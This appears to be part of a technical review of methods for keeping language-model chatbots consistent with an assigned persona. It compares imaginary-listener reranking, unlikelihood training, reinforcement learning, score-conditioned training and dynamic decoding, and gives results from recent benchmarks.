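Prompted listeners have a practical advantage over the persona method because they don't need the model's next-token probabilities. The persona method needs these probabilities under every persona, since it changes the probability of each token before the program picks one. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read them, but they aren't available for every commercial model.

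Models that reason before answering add another difficulty, because the word probabilities in the final answer depend on that reasoning. If the model has already written in its reasoning that the character is blonde, "blonde" may be almost certain even after the program swaps in a distractor persona, so the word would not help the listener identify the right persona.

One way around both problems is to let the model write several complete replies and have a listener choose. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems of this kind. One such system writes candidate messages, builds profiles of the intended readers, simulates their reactions and recommends the best message.

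*On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another, built for a party game. The speaker sees a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and a target number from 0 to 100, then gives a short clue. The listener uses the clue to guess the number. For 70 on the hot–cold scale, one person wrote "early winter", and the average guess was 76.3.

The system generates 32 clues and uses separate listener calls to estimate how likely each clue is to lead to the target. It then picks a clue with probability proportional to the speaker's probability times the listener's. This is Equation 2 with α = 1, applied to whole clues. The next table shows the average distance between guess and target for clues by Qwen3 32B (32 billion parameters). The human figures come from five people's guesses for each of 100 targets.

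| Source of the clue | Qwen3 32B guesses | People guess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, direct answer | 14.39 | 15.48 |
| Same, with listener | 7.66 | 11.92 |
| Qwen3 32B, step-by-step reasoning | 12.25 | 14.23 |
| Same, with listener | 6.79 | 11.61 |
| Human | 9.85 | 8.98 |

The listener clearly helps, even when the model has already reasoned step by step. But only about half of the improvement that Qwen measured carried over to people. Qwen guessed better from the clues chosen with a listener than from the human clues, although people found them worse. A speaker that optimises for a simulated listener partly fits that listener's quirks, so human judges, or at least a different model, need to evaluate a persona chatbot that chooses its replies this way.

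A persona version could work as follows:

1. The chatbot writes n replies, using its own persona.
2. A listener reads each reply with the conversation and estimates the probability that the true persona wrote it, as opposed to a distractor.
3. The program picks reply rⱼ with probability

$$P(r_j)=\frac{L(i\mid r_j,h)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}L(i\mid r_k,h)^{\alpha}}$$

The base speaker's probability doesn't appear because likely replies already turn up more often among the samples. With many samples, this approaches Equation 2 applied to whole replies. Every candidate is ordinary text from the chatbot, so a high α can't produce broken sentences as token reweighting did at α = 10.

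As with captions, the listener can only choose from what the speaker has proposed. In the real example where "blonde" had a probability of about 0.2%, sampling that word 32 times would produce "blonde" at least once only 6% of the time, and sampling it 200 times would do so 33% of the time, though other replies might avoid the contradiction without naming the colour. Picking from 200 continuations worked poorly on GPT-2, but a current model is more likely to have a good reply among its first few. Sampling also takes more computation, since 32 replies of 20 tokens need 640 runs of the model before the listener scores any of them, compared with 60 for the persona method with three personas.

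The quality of the listener matters as well. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) tested a system in which GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, described a target so that it could be told apart from up to eight distractors. With four or eight distractors, the model's descriptions singled out the target better when it could add detail for up to five rounds than when it was prompted once. With four distractors, however, it often kept adding detail after a human judge would have stopped, because it failed to detect that the description was already good enough. A persona listener with the same fault would reject replies that were already consistent.

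A limited search found no test of persona RSA, by token reweighting or by reranking, on a language model from 2025 or 2026. Other recent work combines RSA with language models for different purposes. For example, *(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) uses it to interpret irony. The closest match is *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which also adjusts a model's probabilities during text generation. It estimates how much each persona attribute matters in the current situation and weights a set of rewards accordingly. This addresses a weakness of the 2020 method, which rewards any word that identifies the persona, even when it is irrelevant to the conversation.

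## Persona consistency in current language models and the competing methods

The chatbots in the 2020 experiments ranked a contradiction first more than 40% of the time. Language models are much better now, so an imaginary listener is useful today only if newer models still break character. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they do, though often without contradicting a persona sentence.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

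A chatbot with the persona "I have five cats" contradicts its persona if it says it has never owned a pet. It contradicts an earlier reply if it calls its oldest cat Oscar and later calls the same cat Max, even though the persona doesn't name the cats. It drifts if it starts out as a chatty cat lover and fifty messages later sounds like a generic assistant, which can happen without it saying anything false.

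Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measured something close to each of these. They had small language models play a chat partner, a therapy patient or a student in conversations of 10 to 60 turns, and a larger model judged the results. One score is the share of replies that fit the persona and the assigned role. Another compares each reply with all the earlier ones:

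$$C_{\text{earlier}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\;\min_{i<t} J(r_i,r_t)$$

J is 1 if the judge finds replies rᵢ and rₜ consistent and 0 if not, so a single conflict makes the whole reply count as inconsistent. For the last score, the judge uses the conversation so far to answer questions about the character, and the score is the share of answers that match the persona.

| Role | Model | Fits the persona | Fits earlier replies | Answers match the persona |
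|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | Llama 8B | 61.9% | 99.2% | 75.2% |
| | Gemma 2 2B | 87.1% | 90.0% | 78.0% |
| | Mistral 7B | 95.5% | 98.4% | 79.3% |
| Patient | Llama 8B | 65.7% | 68.1% | 77.9% |
| | Gemma 2 2B | 66.5% | 98.4% | 85.4% |
| | Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 96.4% | 81.0% |
| Student | Llama 8B | 82.4% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| | Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% | 92.8% | 87.0% |
| | Mistral 7B | 72.8% | 97.5% | 89.2% |

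As a chat partner, Llama departed from its persona in 38% of its replies but contradicted its own earlier replies less than 1% of the time. A test for self-contradiction alone would have missed these departures.

The 68.1% figure for Llama playing a patient may overstate how often it contradicted itself. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of pairs, a reply compared with 30 earlier ones has a 26% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. The question-answering score is even less reliable for chat partners, where the judge agreed with human raters only 49.6% of the time.

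### Drift over a hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest drift test covered here. The test had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the spaceship computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose size is not public, and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, ranging from 4 to 49 billion parameters.

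Each conversation lasted just over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. In half of them, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "Where did you grow up?" In the other half, the user made ordinary requests, such as asking for a shortbread recipe. With two question orders and a version without a persona, this gave 36 conversations per model. Luz de Araujo and colleagues then cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the model test questions at each one to see how its answers changed as the conversation got longer.

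A judge model rated the characters' replies on knowledge of their own background, on style, and on whether they avoided references to being a language model. All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and fell further when users made ordinary requests. The models' personality scores also moved away from the characters' and towards those of the same models without a persona.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues checked whether the models were returning to their default behaviour by counting the word patterns that distinguished answers with a persona from answers without one. By the end of the conversations, there were 41% fewer of these patterns (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%). In one example, Gemma 3 27B plays the witch Mary Sibley, and the user asks how to stage a massacre for a TV show. At the start, the model gives a moody answer in character. After 102 rounds, it refuses to help,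 "even for a fictional TV show".

Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted significantly. All seven models date from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. The user's questions were also fixed in advance, whereas a real user might notice the change and ask the model to return to its persona.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan et al., 2026) applies a different test to newer models, including GLM-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B. Each persona filled in a personality questionnaire, then chose what to do in 30 everyday situations and answered 18 open questions. The consistency score is the correlation between how the persona described itself and how it behaved, across six traits such as assertiveness and creative imagination.

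The average correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 for a set of 75 well-known people and fictional characters. They were highest when the prompt stated the traits and lowest when it contained only samples of the character's dialogue. With dialogue alone, GLM-5.1's behaviour correlated at 0.75 with its self-description but only 0.52 with the public's ratings of the character. Noise in the public ratings could explain part of that gap, as could habits of the model that affect both its self-description and its behaviour. Still, the gap resembles Llama's result as a chat partner, in that a model can be self-consistent while playing the wrong character.

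Zhang and colleagues measured language models' personality with separate questions, so their test can't show whether the models drift in a long conversation or forget persona details, such as having cats.

### What an imaginary listener can catch

Kim and colleagues' method targets contradictions of stated facts. The version that uses earlier replies instead of the persona should catch the change from Oscar to Max, although its gains in the generation tests were small.

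Drift is harder to prevent because the character reverts to the default assistant rather than turning into another persona. Suppose a chatbot playing Lestat is asked for a recipe late in a conversation. The base speaker gives the opening word "Certainly" a probability of 0.40 and the more theatrical "Ah" a probability of 0.10. If the distractor is another character who has also drifted toward the assistant, and who gives the words 0.40 and 0.08, α would have to exceed 13 before the chatbot chose "Ah". If the distractor is the plain assistant, which gives them 0.60 and 0.01, an α of 1.7 is enough. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a listener meant to prevent drift needs the model without a persona as one of its distractors.

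Even then, the listener may become less effective in a long conversation. After a hundred rounds, the history contains many examples of the model's earlier replies, so the model may continue in the same voice whichever persona is in the prompt. The listener would then have little evidence for telling the personas apart. The 41% drop in distinguishing patterns is consistent with this, although it was measured in finished replies rather than token probabilities.

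### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training, like the NLI reranking that Welleck and colleagues tested, needs labelled sentence pairs to reduce contradictions. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* applied it to dialogue in 2019.

Ordinary training raises the probability of each token in a human reply. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of each token in a reply that the model should not give. With y⁺ for a good reply, y⁻ for a contradiction and λ for the weight of the penalty, the loss is

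$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t \log p(y^{+}_t)\;-\;\lambda\sum_t \log\big(1-p(y^{-}_t)\big)$$

The penalty is small for tokens to which the model already gives a low probability. At λ = 1, a contradicting token with a probability of 0.06 adds 0.06 to the loss, while one at 0.9 adds 2.3. The loss penalises every token in the contradiction, so in "Mine is brown" it lowers the probability of "Mine" and "is" as well as "brown". Training on the good replies has to raise the probability of the harmless words again.

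The researchers took their contradictions from Dialogue NLI and reported that the training improved logical consistency. They also used the same kind of loss to stop chatbots from copying phrases out of the persona and the conversation. On PersonaChat-style dialogues, the share of copied phrases fell from 11.3% to 3.5%, with almost no change in perplexity. At high α, the imaginary listener increases copying instead.

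A model trained this way needs no extra computation when it runs, because the correction is in its weights. But developers have to anticipate the contradictions when they train it, and a new domain needs new labels. The project page for *Don't Say That!* lists 13 trained models for download, none of them trained against contradictions.

### Reinforcement learning on consistency scores

Abdulhai and colleagues replaced human labels with a language model's judgments. They wanted to simulate people realistically, for instance to train AI tutors, and found that simulated patients with depression tended to seem cured after a few turns. They suspect that training models to be helpful and harmless also makes them too cheerful for such roles.

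One method trains a model by having it play a persona in a conversation with a second model. A judge scores each reply between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the persona. The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The model sees the whole conversation so far before each reply, so it can learn to stay in character throughout.

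Training Llama 3.1 8B with PPO on conversations containing about 39,000 lines for each role raised its persona score by 58.5% for chat partners, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students. These must be relative gains, because adding 58.5 points to the chat partner's 61.9% in the table would exceed 100%. A relative gain of 58.5% would bring that score to about 98%. PPO also beat ordinary fine-tuning and a method that learns from a fixed set of rated replies, and the scores stayed high in longer conversations.

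The gains are large, but the test favours the method because the same kind of judge supplied both the training reward and the final score. People might see a smaller improvement, as they did in the hot-and-cold clue game. Abdulhai and colleagues had people rate dialogues, and the ratings supported the improvement, but the sample was only ten dialogues. The new conversations also used existing personas, so they don't show how well the training transfers to a character new to the model. By contrast, developers can use an imaginary listener with a new character as soon as someone writes the persona.

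Another risk is that a model may avoid contradicting its persona by giving vague replies. Before training, Llama had the lowest persona score as a chat partner, but Abdulhai and colleagues considered its replies more complex than those of the other models. They suspect a trade-off between richness and stability. If they are right, rewarding only consistency could lead a model to give simpler, vaguer replies.

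### Training on response-quality scores

Saggar and colleagues' method, Score Before You Speak, trains a model without a judge or a reward algorithm. It makes altered copies of human replies by replacing one noun at a time. A language model chooses each replacement without seeing the persona, so "I have five cats" might become "I have five dogs". A second program scores each copy by how similar its meaning is to the original, and the original gets 1.0.

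The chatbot then trains on all of these replies, with each reply's score written into the prompt. It learns what replies with different scores, such as 0.8 and 1.0, look like. When the chatbot is in use, the prompt always specifies a score of 1.0.

| Model and data | Version | C score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, PersonaChat | Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.9 | 6.71 |
| | With quality scores | 64.5 | 6.88 |
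| | Damaged replies, but no scores | 43.2 | 7.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ConvAI2 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.1 | 6.63 |
| | With quality scores | 73.1 | 6.98 |
| | Damaged replies, but no scores | 51.1 | 6.81 |

The rows without scores show that the gain doesn't come from having more data. Without the scores, the chatbot learns to make mistakes from the damaged replies.

However, the model doesn't seem to learn a fine scale. When Saggar and colleagues asked a smaller model for a score of 0.95 instead of 1.0, its C score on PersonaChat fell from 66.6 to 54.2. Asking for anything between 0.90 and 0.75 lowered it only slightly more, to between 51 and 52. The model apparently learned little more than how to tell real replies from damaged ones. This may be enough, since in practice the score requested would always be 1.0.

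The similarity score also doesn't measure consistency. A swap from "cats" to "dogs" contradicts the persona but keeps most of the sentence's meaning, so it might score higher than a harmless change of topic. The method needs no contradiction labels, but it needs human dialogues with personas. It also nearly triples the training set, from about 66,000 examples to 189,000 on PersonaChat.

The ConvAI2 test is the most similar of the newer tests to the 2020 generation test, because both use the same 7,801 validation replies. Their C scores still aren't comparable, because Saggar and colleagues report theirs as percentages and used different chatbots and a different search for the best reply. In both studies, the C score rose and the human replies became slightly harder to predict.

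### Persona weighting at decoding time

Persona Dynamic Decoding (Liu and colleagues, 2026), which weights persona attributes by their relevance, is the method most similar to the imaginary listener. It compares the full persona with the same persona minus one attribute, whereas the listener compares different personas.

The method begins by having the model write a draft reply, G. If T is the full prompt and T₋ᵢ is the prompt without attribute i, the importance of the attribute is

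$$I_i=\log\frac{P(G\mid T)}{P(G\mid T_{-i})}$$

An attribute is important if removing it makes the draft much less likely. The program keeps the two most important attributes and writes the real reply token by token. For each candidate token, rᵢ is the log-ratio of its probability with and without attribute i, plus the same log-ratio for the token before it. The new probability is

$$p(y_t)\;\propto\;P(y_t\mid T)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{b}\cdot\frac{\sum_i I_i\,r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}\Big)$$

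The parameter b, which Liu and colleagues write as β, acts like 1/α, so a smaller b gives the persona more influence. Despite the symbol, it is unrelated to listener rationality. In their tests, lowering b improved the replies at first and then made them worse, much as raising α did in the 2020 work.

The square root limits how far any token can move, because it keeps the absolute value of the fraction from exceeding the length of the importance vector, √(ΣIᵢ²). But the imaginary listener can suppress a token almost without limit.

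The importance weights should reduce irrelevant mentions of the persona, but they also make the method prone to missing contradictions. In the hair example, suppose the sentence about blonde hair raises the model's probability for "blonde" from 0.05 to 0.10 and lowers its probability for "brown" from 0.35 to 0.30. If the draft says "blonde", that word adds log(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 to the importance of hair colour, whereas "brown" would add log(0.30/0.35) = −0.15. The method would therefore tend to ignore hair colour when the draft gets it wrong. Liu and colleagues showed that the importance ratings hold up fairly well with lower-quality drafts, but they didn't test drafts that contradict the persona.

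Their results fit this concern. The next table compares the method with putting the full persona in the prompt, on a benchmark of characters from Chinese novels and scripts. A reward model gives the scores, and higher is better in every column.

| Model | Method | Accurate knowledge | Avoids knowledge the character lacks | Speaking style | Average of five measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Persona prompt | 2.96 | 2.99 | 2.94 | 2.83 |
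| | Dynamic decoding | 2.93 | 2.99 | 3.01 | 2.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | Persona prompt | 2.72 | 2.44 | 2.53 | 2.62 |
| | Dynamic decoding | 2.68 | 3.03 | 2.96 | 2.81 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Persona prompt | 2.95 | 3.37 | 3.12 | 2.83 |
| | Dynamic decoding | 3.03 | 3.40 | 3.63 | 3.26 |

Speaking style improved on all three models. Accurate knowledge, the measure closest to not contradicting the character's facts, hardly changed. When GPT-4o compared pairs of replies on the same benchmark, it chose dynamic decoding over the persona prompt by 48.7% to 38.5% for Qwen 7B and by 39.1% to 31.3% for Llama. The remaining comparisons were ties.

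Liu and colleagues also tested OPAD, an earlier decoding method that steers towards a single fixed preference. On the two smaller models in the table, it averaged 2.61 and 2.59, slightly worse than the persona prompt alone. OPAD has no listener, so its scores provide little direct evidence about RSA, but they suggest that constantly pushing towards the persona can do more harm than good when the model already follows prompts well.

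### What each method needs

| Method | Labels | Training | Token probabilities when replying | Extra work per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary listener | None with random distractors | None | Yes | One run per distractor for each token |
| Unlikelihood training | Contradictions | Yes | No | None |
| Reinforcement learning | None, but a judge model | Yes, with many simulated conversations | No | None |
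| Quality scores | None, but human persona dialogues | Yes, on nearly three times the data | No | A few tokens in the prompt |
| Dynamic decoding | None | None | Yes | A draft, then one run per chosen attribute for each token |

The imaginary listener with two distractors and dynamic decoding with two attributes each run the model three times per token. Dynamic decoding also writes and scores the draft. Training is worthwhile for a company that runs one character for millions of users, but someone who creates a new character every day would save more by adjusting probabilities.

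No published work directly compares any of the three newer methods with the imaginary listener. Abdulhai and colleagues mention the listener as earlier work but didn't test it, and neither Saggar and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues include it among their baselines. Their scores come from different models, personas and judges, so they can't be used to rank the methods. I can only guess that reinforcement learning would do best on drift, because it is the only one of the methods trained on whole conversations.

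### Can a character be too consistent?

All of these methods treat the persona as fixed. In *Beyond Static Persona Consistency*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake because role-playing systems confuse a stable identity with unchanging emotions. As a result, characters either repeat themselves robotically or collapse in long conversations. They propose keeping long-term traits constant while letting stress and mood change with events in the conversation.

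Their system has a critic that scores coherence, a store of past cases and a component that corrects drift. It raised the critic's score by 16% to 84% on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2. Because the critic is part of the system, this is weak evidence that people would find the characters more convincing.

The objection is reasonable, and Abdulhai and colleagues concede much of it. They say their reward may penalise justified changes, such as when a patient feels better after good advice. An imaginary listener has the same problem. If one of the persona's five cats dies during the conversation, the persona description still lists five, and the listener would tend to push the chatbot back to that number.

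However, the objection applies more to moods and opinions than to facts like hair colour or a childhood home, which rarely change during a chat. A developer could give the listener only the sentences that should stay fixed and leave the rest of the persona to the base speaker. The developer would also have to update those sentences when the story changes the facts, for example by changing the number of cats to four.
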